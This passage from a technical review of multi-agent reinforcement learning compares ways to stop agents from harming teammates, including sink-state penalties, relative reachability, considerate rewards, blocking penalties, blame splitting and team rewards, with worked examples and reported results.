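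Agent 2 behaves best if its event set includes both yellow and red, because it then avoids red only while red is dangerous. But that split gives each agent three events instead of two, so it gets a worse size score. A search that accepted both splits would choose the one with smaller sets, unless the designer listed yellow and red as required events for both agents.

### What the size of the penalty does

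Agents in these grids sometimes slip, so they risk landing on a dangerous square when they walk past it. The size of the penalty determines how much risk they will accept to save time.

In an invented example, an agent can reach its goal by a safe route of 20 steps or a short one of 10. On the short route, it has an accident at step 5 with probability q. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, an accident leads to a sink with a penalty of p, and the discount factor is 0.95. The expected values of the two routes are

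- safe route: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.358
- short route: (1 − q) · 0.95¹⁰ − q · p · 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.599 · (1 − q) − 0.774 · q · p

With a penalty of 0, the short route has the higher value if q is below about 0.40. The ten extra steps on the safe route reduce the reward by 40 per cent, which is as bad for the agent as a 40 per cent chance of losing it all. With a penalty of 1, the agent takes the short route only if q is below about 0.175.

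This choice may have a very different value for the team. If q is 0.35 and the penalty is 0, the short route is worth 0.389 to the agent and the safe one 0.358, so the agent takes the short route and has an accident about one time in three. If three agents each face this choice and any accident ruins the team task, the team succeeds only 27 per cent of the time. It would succeed every time if each agent took the safe route, which is ten steps longer. A penalty of 1 would make all three do so.

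A penalty of 1 is still not enough for smaller risks. If q is 0.15, each agent takes the short route, and the team avoids accidents only 61 per cent of the time. For a discount factor γ, the highest risk at which the short route still pays is

q* = γ⁵ · (1 − γ¹⁰) / (γ⁵ + p)

The table gives this limit for the discount factors used in the experiments. Neary and colleagues use 0.9. Shah and colleagues use 0.95 for Cooperative Buttons and Repairs, 0.97 for Four-Buttons and 0.99 for the two Overcooked kitchens.

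| Discount factor | Limit with penalty 0 | Limit with penalty 1 | Limit with penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 65% | 24% | 3.6% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 17.5% | 2.9% |
| 0.97 | 26% | 12% | 2.1% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 5% | 0.8% |

Discounting affects the agent's choice of route as much as the penalty does. Without discounting, the safe route would be worth 1 and the short route at most 1 − q, so the agent would choose the safe route even with a penalty of 0. Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the limit by more than raising the penalty from 0 to 1 does. But a discount factor close to 1 also gives the agent less reason to hurry, so the agent may keep its teammates waiting.

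A designer can also work out the penalty from the risk the team can tolerate. At a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty would have to be about 30 to make the agent refuse any short route with an accident risk above 1 per cent. This calculation assumes that a safe route exists and that the designer knows the lengths of both routes and where the hazard is. Without a safe route, an agent facing a penalty of 1 would do better to stand still once the accident risk q exceeded about 0.44.

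### Changing the penalty from −1 to 0

Shah and colleagues use accident-avoidance machines for the subtasks in their experiments, but with a reward of 0 for entering the sink instead of −1. The sink still deters the agent, but less strongly. In the two-route example, with the discount factor they use for Repairs, the agent would accept a risk of 40 per cent instead of 17.5 per cent.

Reward machines in the literature often have a sink state with no penalty. Toro Icarte and colleagues' reward machine for the coffee task has one. *FORM* (2025), which learns reward machines written in first-order logic, likewise includes a rejecting state in each machine and gives a reward of 1 only for reaching the accepting state.

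Shah and colleagues give no reason for the change, but a penalty could have interfered with how they choose between splits. Their method decides which split to train next by adding up the rewards that agents have earned on each subtask, and in their experiments old episodes count as much as recent ones. With a penalty of 1, a subtask on which an agent had 50 accidents early in training would be 50 points behind one on which the agent ran out of time instead. It would take 50 successes to make up the difference, so the method might neglect a good split because its agents had many early accidents. With a reward of 0, accidents and timeouts count the same.

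They also report no test that compares the two values, so their results do not establish whether the penalty was necessary. Their agents succeeded at Four-Buttons with a sink worth 0, but they also received a small reward when the whole team succeeded, which gave them another reason to avoid pressing red too early. An agent that trains alone under the original method does not get this team reward. If its sink is also worth 0, it can lose only the discounted reward for its own subtask in an accident.

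## Penalties based on how far a teammate is set back

A sink state deters an agent only from events that the designer has listed, so it does not protect against unforeseen hazards. Other penalties lower an agent's reward according to measured harm, which is the difference between the state the agent brought about and the state that would otherwise have held.

### The general form

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract the penalty from the task reward at every step:

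r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here s′ is the baseline, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β is the weight of the penalty. A designer has to choose the baseline and the measure, and decide whose objectives the measure should reflect, because a change that doesn't matter to one agent can ruin another's subtask.

The penalty's weight has to deter harm that merely saves time but allow harm that the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot that breaks a vase on the shortest path with one that breaks eggs for an omelette. The penalty should outweigh the few steps saved by walking through the vase, but not the reward for the omelette. An agent trained only on the penalty stops doing the task. In *RLVP* (2026), training on a penalty without a task reward ended in zero task success on every run.

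Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that scored best. The score reflects what the designer really wants, and the agent never observes it. A designer who trains teammates separately would have to run the whole team to get such a score.

### Relative reachability

One simple measure is how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

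R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. With γ_r = 1, it is the probability that the agent can reach y at all.

A penalty of 1 − R(s; s′), which they call unreachability, hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. After breaking one vase, the agent can break a hundred more at no extra cost. Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state x in the set S of all states, and averaging the loss:

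d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a robot can knock over any of three vases in a room. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are eight combinations, and the robot can reach all of them at the start. Once it has broken one vase, it can reach only four, so with γ_r = 1 the penalty is 0.5. The penalty rises to 0.75 after two vases and 0.875 after three. Unreachability would be 1 in all three cases. Taking the maximum with 0 means the agent gets no credit for making new states reachable.

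Krakovna and colleagues compared the unreachability and relative reachability penalties in a small grid where a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Any push is irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Agents with the unreachability penalty took the short route with every baseline tested, while agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer one.

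### Choosing the baseline

Using the starting state as the baseline, the most obvious choice, can lead an agent to stop others from acting. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal just as fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Without any penalty, it usually left the dish alone and scored 0.8 out of 1. With a relative reachability penalty and the starting state as the baseline, it scored 0 because it removed the dish. Once the person eats the sushi, no state with the sushi intact is reachable, so the agent loses reward unless it stops the person from eating.

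Teammates often make irreversible changes, such as putting onions in a soup. An agent that learned alongside them with this penalty would have a reason to stop them from doing their work. An agent that trains alone would not learn this behaviour, because it has no teammates during training.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is not penalised for the meal. But this baseline can reward the agent for undoing its own work. In another grid, the agent earns 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt.

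Krakovna and colleagues therefore favour the stepwise inaction baseline, the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its last action. Each action then lowers the reward once, when the agent takes it, and undoing it later gains nothing. To catch delayed harm, such as from placing a vase on a moving belt, the calculation simulates what would follow from the actual and baseline states if the agent stayed idle, and compares the results. Relative reachability with this baseline passed all three tests.

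The penalty can still fail where doing nothing is dangerous. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing will crash, so a penalty measured against doing nothing would not discourage the driver from spilling coffee in the car.

A lone learner can compute relative reachability without knowing anything about its teammates, because it estimates reachability from its own experience. The experiments, however, used a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The measure also needs a value for every pair of states. A grid with 100 squares and three vases, each either intact or broken, has 800 states and so 640,000 pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact form is impractical beyond small grids.

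### Whose options the penalty measures

Relative reachability measures what the acting agent itself can still do. This is enough to protect the decorations in the coffee office, because neither the coffee carrier nor the duster can mend a broken one. Breaking a decoration therefore reduces the carrier's own options as well as the duster's, and the designer does not have to list "decoration broken" as an event.

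The reachability penalty does not help with the doorway. A robot parked there can move out at any time, so every state remains reachable, and with γ_r = 1 its penalty is 0. Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner and others, has the same limitation because it also measures the agent's own ability. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, this method replaces reachability with the agent's ability to earn a range of arbitrary rewards, and counts gains as well as losses.

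Suppose the designer instead measured V₂(s), the reward that the second robot can expect from state s. Whether the first robot clears the doorway would then depend on the baseline. The inaction baseline assumes that the first robot never left its starting place, so the doorway is free. The robot therefore loses reward for every step it stands in the doorway and gains by leaving. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, which did best in the tests by Krakovna and colleagues, standing still is the same as doing nothing. The first robot loses reward once, for stepping into the doorway, but loses nothing by staying there and gets nothing back for stepping out, so the second robot would be left stuck.

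Self-driving cars raise the same question about baselines. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add a courtesy term to a car's costs, which is the extra cost that the car causes another driver:

max{0, driver's cost given the car's plan − driver's cost in the alternative}

Researchers have tested three assumptions about what an autonomous car would otherwise have done: not been there, done all it could to help the driver, or carried on as before. In one simulation, the driver wants to turn right while the autonomous car approaches from the left. If the car would otherwise have kept its speed, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the car isn't penalised for going first and does so. Under either of the other assumptions, it brakes and lets the driver turn.

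To compute this term, the car needs the other driver's cost function and a prediction of how the driver will respond. In a team, training each teammate alone provides half of this information, because its value estimates then describe how well it would do if the other agents were absent, which is one of the three alternatives. The other half is an estimate of how well the teammate would do with the learner in its way.

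### Rewarding an agent for what it leaves to others

*Be Considerate* uses other agents' expected rewards directly. It deals with one learning agent in a place that others will use later, such as a student kitchen. The others follow fixed policies and act only after the learner has finished. On every step but the last, the learner receives its own reward r₁ times a coefficient α₁. On the last step, which ends in state s′, it receives

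α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ determine how much the agent's own reward and other agents' prospects count. F is built from value functions V, each of which gives the total future reward that somebody could expect from s′. The learner may be unsure which value function is right, so each has a probability P(V). The paper tries three versions of F:

- the average, Σ P(V) · V(s′);
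- the worst case, which is the lowest V(s′) among all value functions with a probability above 0;
- the average without credit for improvements, Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state.

Only the last version penalises only harm, since the other two also reward the agent for helping. In one example, six agents with separate entrances take turns to play with a doll, and the learner decides where to leave it. The learner leaves the doll near the majority when using the average, and minimises the distance for the furthest agent when using the worst case. With the version that gives no credit for improvements, it leaves the doll where it was, because any move would make things worse for agent 6.

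The table compares the average version with two alternatives in four kitchen scenarios. One alternative has no added reward. In the other, based on later work by Krakovna and others, the agent considers how well it could do the next task itself. The table lists the extra steps taken by the learner and then by the next agent, relative to each doing its task from the starting state without regard for anyone else.

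| Added reward based on | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, next agent fails | 0, next agent fails | 0, next agent fails | 0, 0 |
| The learner's own ability | 1, 0 | 1, next agent fails | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The next agent's ability | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad scenario, either added reward makes the learner close the fridge, which keeps the remaining food from spoiling. The two rewards have different effects when the next agent's abilities differ from the learner's. In the peanut scenario, the next agent has an allergy, so the kitchen needs to be disinfected, which takes two steps, while cleaning takes only one. A learner that has no allergy and imagines itself as the next cook only cleans. In the salt scenario, a tall learner leaves the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter agent takes longer to get it. In the cookie scenario, the learner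 helps the next agent by switching on the oven in advance.

These scenarios are tiny, and the learner knew the next agent's value function exactly, so they show only that the measure works when its inputs are correct.

Another variant measures only whether others can still start their tasks. In a grid with a locked mail room, the learner has to leave the key in one of three places. Two of five possible successors can enter the nearest place, four can enter the next, and all five can enter the furthest. The added reward is α₂ times the share of successors who could get the key, and each step reduces the learner's reward by 1. Ignoring discounting, with α₂ = 5 the middle place earns 5 · (0.8 − 0.4) = 2 more than the nearest, enough to offset two extra steps. With α₂ = 25 the furthest place earns 25 · (1 − 0.8) = 5 more than the middle one, enough for another five steps. In the experiment, the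 learner chose the nearest place at α₂ = 1, the middle one at 5 and the furthest at 25.

### What a lone learner would need to know

Of the measures here that use other agents' objectives, the one in *Be Considerate* fits isolated training best, because the learner never has to meet the other agents. The learner doesn't need to know how many there are or what actions they can take, but someone has to supply their value functions and the probabilities of those functions. *Be Considerate* warns that errors in these could make the agent harmful, and that agents may measure their rewards on very different scales. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to agents working among people with differing values, whose value functions would be even harder to specify.

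The value tables that a team's members have already learned lack the estimates this penalty needs. The second robot trained in an empty building, so it has no estimate of its prospects when another robot is standing in the doorway. The designer would have to train it again with a motionless obstacle placed in turn in each square where the first robot might stop. With a hundred such squares, its table would be a hundred times larger.

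The first robot's training would also have to change. Its episodes currently end on delivery, when the robot is always in the doorway, regardless of what it has learned. If an episode ended when the robot chose to stop, stopping in the doorway would add 0 to its reward and stopping beside the doorway would add a positive amount. Any α₂ above 0 would then be enough to make the robot move out of the doorway, because it would already have collected its own reward.

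The paper notes that the learner may put off finishing if other agents' future rewards are negative, for instance because they receive −1 at each step, since the learner's last step then brings it a loss. The paper proves that this cannot happen under the average version if there is no discounting and the learner's reward is negative at every step. It also cannot happen with the reward machines of Neary and colleagues, whose rewards are always 0 or 1 and so never negative.

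A more serious limitation is that the added reward covers only what happens after the learner has finished. If agent 1 presses a blue button first while agent 2 waits for yellow, the final state is the same as if agent 1 had pressed yellow first, so agent 1 receives no penalty for delaying agent 2.

An earlier and longer version of *Be Considerate* covers agents that act simultaneously. At every step, the learner receives α₁ times its own reward plus α₂ times its estimate of the reward the other agent has just received. In one example, two agents must each build a box in a workshop with only one key. One agent is the learner, and the other follows a fixed, hand-written policy. Each step carries a penalty of 1. With α₁ = 1, the rewards are as follows.

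| α₂ | Learner | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest values of the coefficient α₂, the learner leaves with the key. It would lose 1 by returning the key and save the second agent 90, so it returns it once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. When α₂ exceeds 1, the learner lets the second agent use the key first. This delays the learner by 8 steps and saves the second agent 8, so the team gains nothing.

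An agent training in isolation could not compute this version as it stands, because the reward depends on what the other agent experiences at each step. The training program would have to simulate the teammate, including its policy, so the training would no longer be isolated.

### The blocking penalty in pathfinding

In pathfinding, a shortest-path search can measure a setback in steps. *SCRIMP* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) trains agents to reach separate goals on a grid, and agents stay on the grid after they arrive. The penalty is 0.3 for moving or for waiting away from the goal, zero for waiting on the goal, 2 for a collision and 1 for blocking. An agent counts as blocking if its presence makes another agent's shortest path more than 10 steps longer.

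If the penalty applies at every step, it makes giving way the better choice. An agent that sits on its goal for ten steps while blocking a corridor loses 10, but one that steps aside for those ten steps loses 3. However, the threshold leaves a lot of interference unpunished. An agent could lengthen the paths of five teammates by 10 steps each without penalty. Adding 11 steps to one teammate's path incurs the same penalty as cutting that teammate off completely.

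An agent in SCRIMP sees only the squares next to its own, so it usually can't see whose path it is blocking. It receives messages from the other agents, and its network learns to predict whether it is blocking anyone. Wang and colleagues trained teams of eight and tested teams of up to 128. With 128 agents on a 40-by-40 grid with obstacles on 30 per cent of the squares, SCRIMP solved 58 per cent of the tasks, while a central planner given five minutes per task solved 20 per cent. Wang and colleagues also tested versions without the communication, the tie-breaking rule or the exploration bonus, but none without the blocking penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

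SCRIMP trains its agents together, but a designer could adapt the penalty for a lone learner. The calculation requires a map and each teammate's position and goal, but not its policy. The training program could draw random positions and goals for absent teammates, then search for each teammate's path with and without the learner in the way. If a doorway is the only link between two equal halves of a building, about half of these random trips go through it. A robot parked there would lose about 0.5 per step for each imaginary teammate, which is more than the 0.3 penalty for moving. Random positions alone, as in the lone environment of Varricchione and colleagues, would put a teammate in the doorway too rarely to give the robot a reason to leave.

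Two recent systems handle congestion without identifying which robot is in the way. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a robot earns 0.5 when it first reaches its goal and another 1 when all the robots are at their goals at once, and loses 1 for a collision. The shared bonus gives a robot a reason to let others pass, but only if the robots train together. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) trains a single learner to choose the order in which a planner finds routes for the robots. The learner loses 1,000 for each robot whose next planned moves are all waits, and another 1,000 for each robot that the planner can't find a route for.

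Planners that search for all agents' routes at once don't need a separate penalty for delaying teammates. The survey *Where Paths Collide* (2025) describes planners that forbid collisions and minimise the total number of steps all agents need. A delay to a teammate therefore adds as much to the total as an equal delay to the agent that caused it.

### Splitting the blame for joint harm

Some harm has no single culprit, as when several warehouse robots with large shelves block a corridor together. Rustagi and Saisubramanian divide the penalty for such harm among the robots with an algorithm called RECON. Their method has four steps:

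1. Each robot works out the best policy for its own task, ignoring the others.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty that these policies would cause together.
3. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, RECON splits it into a separate penalty for each robot.
4. The robots work out new policies, taking their own penalties into account.

The split depends on what each robot could have changed. For a joint state s with penalty R(s), RECON considers the reachable states that differ only in features the robot controls and that matter for the harm, such as the size of the shelf it carries. Let m_i be the lowest penalty among those states and R* the highest penalty possible in any state. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot i's share is

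B_i = R(s) · b_i / Σ b_j, where b_i = ½ · (R* + R(s) − m_i)

In an invented example, robots A and B are carrying large shelves through a corridor and robot C is carrying a small one. The penalty is 0 for one large shelf, 6 for two and 12 for three, so R(s) is 6 and R* is 12. The penalty would fall to 0 if either A or B had a small shelf, but C can't reduce it because it already has a small shelf.

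| Robot | Lowest penalty it could bring about | b | Share of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 2.25 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 2.25 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 1.50 |

C receives a quarter of the blame for something it could not prevent. This happens because of the R* in the formula, which Rustagi and Saisubramanian include so that no share is negative or larger than the whole penalty. A higher R* makes the shares more equal. If the worst state anywhere in the warehouse had a penalty of 100, C would receive 1.92, almost as much as the 2.04 that A and B would each receive.

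Splits based on the robots' original policies also do not cover situations that arise only after the robots change their behaviour. Two extended versions of RECON therefore train a model to predict penalties in new states. One of them also trains the model on the alternative states from the blame calculation.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated three settings, with five layouts each. Underwater robots carried chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots cooked near smelly bins, and warehouse robots moved shelves. Only the half of the robots with the most blame changed their policies. RECON and its extended versions still reduced the harm more than the alternatives in all three settings and across a range of team sizes. For 100 robots, RECON took about 4 minutes in the underwater setting, 12 in the warehouse and 205 in the kitchen.

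Two real robots were also tested on a map where some harm was unavoidable. They were in harmful states 40 per cent of the time with their original policies, 10 per cent with the extended version of RECON, and 47 per cent with a method adapted from *Be Considerate*. The adaptation replaced other agents' future rewards with their share of the blame, so its poor result is weak evidence against the original method.

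RECON does not suit an agent that learns alone, because although each robot plans by itself, the monitor needs every robot's policy and a model of which combinations are harmful. A designer could run the monitor once between isolated training and deployment, if the agents can then retrain with their new penalties. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) also scales penalties by each agent's responsibility for harm, and derives the smallest penalty that keeps the harm within a chosen limit.

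### Ranking the task above the harm

Rustagi and Saisubramanian do not subtract the blame from the task reward, so they need no weight β. Their robots use a lexicographic order, in which the task comes first and the penalty only decides between actions that are good enough for the task. If Q(s, a) is the value of action a for the task, a robot keeps the actions for which

max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) · δ

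and picks the one with the least expected harm. The slack δ is the amount of task reward that the robot may give up. With a slack of 0, the robot avoids harm only when doing so costs it nothing. Rustagi and Saisubramanian note that some harm can therefore remain even if every robot changes its policy. The order also limits the damage from unfair blame, since robot C in the example would never do its own task less well because of it.

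The order suits harm that leaves every robot's task intact. But harm between teammates means that somebody's subtask suffers, and a strict ranking would put each agent's own subtask above everyone else's. This would still solve the doorway problem if the first robot kept acting after delivery. With no task reward left to earn, all its actions would be equally good for its task, so the penalty would determine which one it chose. But an agent that could spare a teammate a long wait by walking one extra step would not take it unless the slack allowed it.

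*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that uses the opposite order. It keeps separate value estimates for its task and for norm violations, first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations, and then picks the best of these for its task. The paper advises against turning violations into a penalty that the agent can trade against reward. But if blocking a doorway counted as a violation, a robot whose box belongs in that doorway would never deliver it as long as it had any alternative, even if its teammate would have to wait only one step.

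## Training agents together with a reward for team success

The penalties described so far require someone to know beforehand what would harm a teammate, or at least what the teammate is trying to do. If agents train together, each can learn by trial and error which of its habits make the team fail, and a reward for completing the team task encourages it to drop them. Shah and colleagues use this approach in Learning Optimal Task Decompositions (LOTaD), which keeps the subtasks and reward machines of earlier methods but trains all the agents in the same environment.

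### A robot with nothing left to earn

The motivating example is the Repairs task, in which two of three robots meet at headquarters and the team then visits a red and a yellow station. The robots move on a 7 by 12 grid, and each observes only its own position. Robot 3 can finish its subtask at the yellow station and then stay in the hazardous region. Only one robot can be in that region at a time, so robot 2 cannot reach the red station. If robot 3 earns a reward only for its own subtask, it can earn nothing more after finishing, and the episode ends after 400 steps with the red station unvisited.

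An accident-avoidance machine would not prevent this, because robot 3 triggers only one event, reaching the yellow station, and the task requires that. Nobody knows about the region in advance, either. Penalising robots for standing still anywhere would not work, because the first robot to reach headquarters has to wait there for another. The reward machines that Shah and colleagues use also have no transitions out of their final states, so robot 3's machine could not penalise anything the robot did after visiting the station.

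Some simulators avoid the problem by removing agents that have reached their goals, although a real robot would still be in the building. The driving simulator in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) removes a car when it reaches its goal because it is unclear what the car should do next.

### Seeing the team's progress and sharing in its success

In LOTaD, all agents use the same neural network as their policy. It has four inputs:

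- the agent's own observation, such as its position;
- the split chosen for the current episode;
- the current stage of the agent's subtask;
- the team task and its current stage.

Thanks to the last input, robot 3 can tell that the red station is still waiting for a visit. LOTaD also gives every agent a small reward when the team task is complete, on top of the reward for its own subtask. If an agent finishes its subtask at step t, the team finishes at step T and the team reward is w, the agent's discounted return is

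γ^t + w · γ^T

Once robot 3 has visited the yellow station, the first term no longer changes. Staying in the region then earns nothing, while leaving earns the team reward as soon as robot 2 has reached the red station. In principle, any w above 0 makes leaving the better choice. To learn that leaving lets the team succeed, robot 3 only has to leave by chance in some early episodes.

A small team reward does much less to prevent delays that an agent causes while it is still working. In the earlier example, agent 1 has to press a blue and a yellow button, and agent 2 is waiting for yellow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressing blue first lets agent 1 finish at step 20 and the team at step 40, while pressing yellow first lets agent 1 finish at step 22 and the team at step 30. With γ = 0.95, pressing yellow first lowers agent 1's own reward by about 0.035 and raises the discounted team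 reward by 0.086 · w. Agent 1 therefore presses yellow first only if w is above about 0.41. With a team reward of w = 0.1, it would press blue first and delay the team by ten steps to finish two steps sooner itself.

Raising w would fix this, but an idle robot would again earn a substantial reward for its teammates' work, which is the problem that subtasks are meant to solve. Shah and colleagues describe the team reward as small but don't give its size. The guide to the *LOTaD* code lists the reward's weight as an adjustable setting.

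### Choosing a split during training

LOTaD generates its candidate splits with the search method of Smith, Neary and Topcu. It scores the valid splits by the size and balance of their event sets, with weights of 2 and 0.5, and keeps the ten best.

Repairs shows why the method does not just take the top split. In one valid split, robots 1 and 2 meet at headquarters, and robot 2 then visits both stations. In another, robots 1 and 3 meet, robot 2 visits the yellow station and leaves the region, and robot 3 visits the red one. The second split is faster on this map, but the reward machine contains no information about distances, so the agents have to try both.

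At the start of each episode, the method picks one of the ten candidate splits using the Upper Confidence Bounds rule. The rule favours splits whose subtasks have earned high rewards, but adds a bonus for those the agents have rarely tried. Because one network learns all the candidates, practice on a poor split can still help with others. For example, a robot whose only job in some episodes is to reach headquarters can use that skill later, when its subtask continues to the red station.

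The formula for past rewards has a weakness. For each subtask, it computes

V = Σ α^(H − h) · r_h

where r_h is the reward in episode h, H is the latest episode and α sets how fast old rewards fade. Shah and colleagues argue that recent rewards are the better guide, but their experiments use α = 1, so nothing fades and V grows with every success. A split that earned 0.3 on average over 100 episodes would have a total of 30, while one that earned 0.6 over 20 episodes would have 12. The rule would go on choosing the worse split, because the exploration bonus is usually less than 1 with the setting they used. With α = 0.9, the totals would be about 3.0 and 5.3, and the better split would win.

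In a test on Four-Buttons with ten random seeds, learning was harder with very few or very many candidate splits. A short list may contain no good split, and LOTaD cannot find one outside the list. A long list takes more exploration.

### How well the teams did

LOTaD earned more reward than ATAD, which fixes one split of the team task before training, in all five environments. Agents that each received the whole task did worst in all five. In the Overcooked kitchens, LOTaD's splits helped even though the steps of the recipe must be done in order. One agent could put the onions in the pot while the other fetched a plate and waited for the soup.

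The comparison with ATAD slightly favours LOTaD because LOTaD's curves plot the best current reward among all ten candidates, and the highest of ten noisy measurements tends to be too high. The comparison also does not measure the benefit of joint training. According to the code's guide, running the program with a single candidate uses ATAD's top split, so the two methods seem to differ only in how they choose the split.

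The evidence on interference comes from the ablation mentioned earlier, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. Shah and colleagues removed the input that describes the team task and its current stage.

| Environment | Agents | Can agents obstruct each other? | Effect of removing the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 3 | Yes, in the hazardous region | Team largely fails |
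| Overcooked, Cramped Corridor | 2 | Yes, in front of the pot | Slower and less stable learning |
| Overcooked, Asymmetric Advantages | 2 | No | No significant effect |
| Cooperative Buttons | 3 | No | No significant effect |
| Four-Buttons | 2 | No | No significant effect |

The input made a difference only where agents could get in each other's way, which is good evidence that it helps them deal with interference. Performance may have suffered more in Repairs than in Cramped Corridor because the Repairs robots see only their own positions, while Overcooked agents see more of the kitchen.

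It is less clear why the robots in Repairs need the input. Robot 3 could follow the rule "leave the region once your subtask is done" without it, because the stage of its own subtask already shows that it has finished. The input may help robot 2, which can learn from it that somebody has visited the yellow station, so the region may soon be free. It may also make the team reward easier to learn from, since the reward comes at times that look random to an agent that cannot follow the team's progress.

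The ablation also doesn't show how much the team reward contributes, because Shah and colleagues did not test a version that kept the input and dropped the reward. In that version, a finished robot would still have the information that its teammate was waiting, but it would get no reward for moving. It might still wander out, because the training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), includes a bonus for varied actions, but only an experiment could show how often that would be enough.

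### The cost in shared information

Shah and colleagues concede that LOTaD requires more information sharing than may be practical. Every agent has to follow the stage of the team task, so all agents must receive the same events. In Neary and colleagues' split of Cooperative Buttons, agent 1 needs to follow three of the eight events, agent 2 five and agent 3 four. With LOTaD, each has to follow all eight, even after training. If a message gets lost, a robot that has finished its part might not know that another robot is waiting. Each agent still chooses its own actions, so sharing the information does not require a central controller.

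Training also becomes less convenient, because a designer must simulate the other robots to train any one of them. Changing one robot's subtask or abilities may mean retraining the whole team.

### An individual reward that does not encourage haste

Ameesh Shah and Sanjit Seshia, two of the researchers behind LOTaD, also worked on *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which trains teams for many tasks at once. Each agent sees the whole environment and every agent's remaining task. The team earns 1 when all tasks are complete. The individual reward is a form of potential-based shaping, which pays an agent for the change in a quantity Φ:

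F = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ is 1 if the agent has completed its own task and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, the agent receives 0.99 for finishing. From then on, Φ is 1 both before and after each step, so the agent loses 0.01 per step until the episode ends. A finished agent therefore has a reason to help the others finish sooner.

Over a whole episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these payments is γ^T if the agent has finished its task, no matter when it finished. In the example with the blue and yellow buttons, agent 1 would gain nothing by finishing its own subtask two steps earlier, so it would press yellow first to end the episode sooner. With LOTaD's reward, w would have to be at least 0.23 for agent 1 to do the same at this discount factor. The method relies on a 2011 proof by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko that this kind of shaping does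 not change which behaviour is best for the team.

The trained agents learned to make way for each other and to help. In one layout, an agent has to stand on a button to open a door. One agent waited in the doorway and held the door open so both could enter the room together instead of taking turns. In another case, an agent without a task opened a door to give its teammate a shorter route, then kept out of its way.

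The experiments also support giving agents up-to-date information about the tasks. In the two-agent layouts, agents that saw only the tasks assigned at the start, and had to track progress with a memory network, never succeeded more than half the time. The best method had limits with larger teams and longer tasks. In one four-agent layout, teams that had to visit locations in a given order succeeded 75 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent when the tasks could have twice as many stages as in training. The method also assumes even more shared information than LOTaD does, because every agent sees the whole environment.

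### Learning alone first, then together

Joint training doesn't have to start from scratch. Mohseni-Kabir, Isele and Fujimura (2019), in *Interaction-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents with Individual Goals*, let each agent first learn to reach its own goal in an empty environment. They then froze that policy and put the agents together. A further network, which also receives estimates of the other agents' positions and speeds, learned a correction that the agent adds to the output of its solo policy. In this stage, the reward is

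R_together = R_alone − C · [1 if there is a conflict, otherwise 0]

In the experiments, a conflict was a collision. Reaching the goal earned 1 and a collision cost 1, before scaling.

The solo stage is meant to stop agents from learning each other's early mistakes. When agents learn together from the start, one often improves faster, and the other adapts to whatever it is doing at the time. The researchers compared their method with one that trains agents together throughout and tells each what the others are doing. They trained both methods with five random seeds and tested the results on 1,000 episodes. An episode counted as a success if every agent reached its goal.

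| Task | Together throughout | Alone, then together | Alone, then together, with unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars changing lanes, fixed goals | 97.9% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| Two cars changing lanes, random goals | 0% | 94.3% | 69.2% |
| Two robots crossing paths | 36.9% | 91.0% | 77.1% |
| Three robots crossing paths | 0% | 88.0% | 68.9% |

When goals were random, one of the two cars that trained together throughout learned its route, while the other learned only to avoid crashing. When Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues combined agents from different training runs (last column), success fell by 14 to 25 percentage points in the three harder tasks, so the agents had partly learned the habits of particular partners. A team that replaces a member after training could face the same problem.

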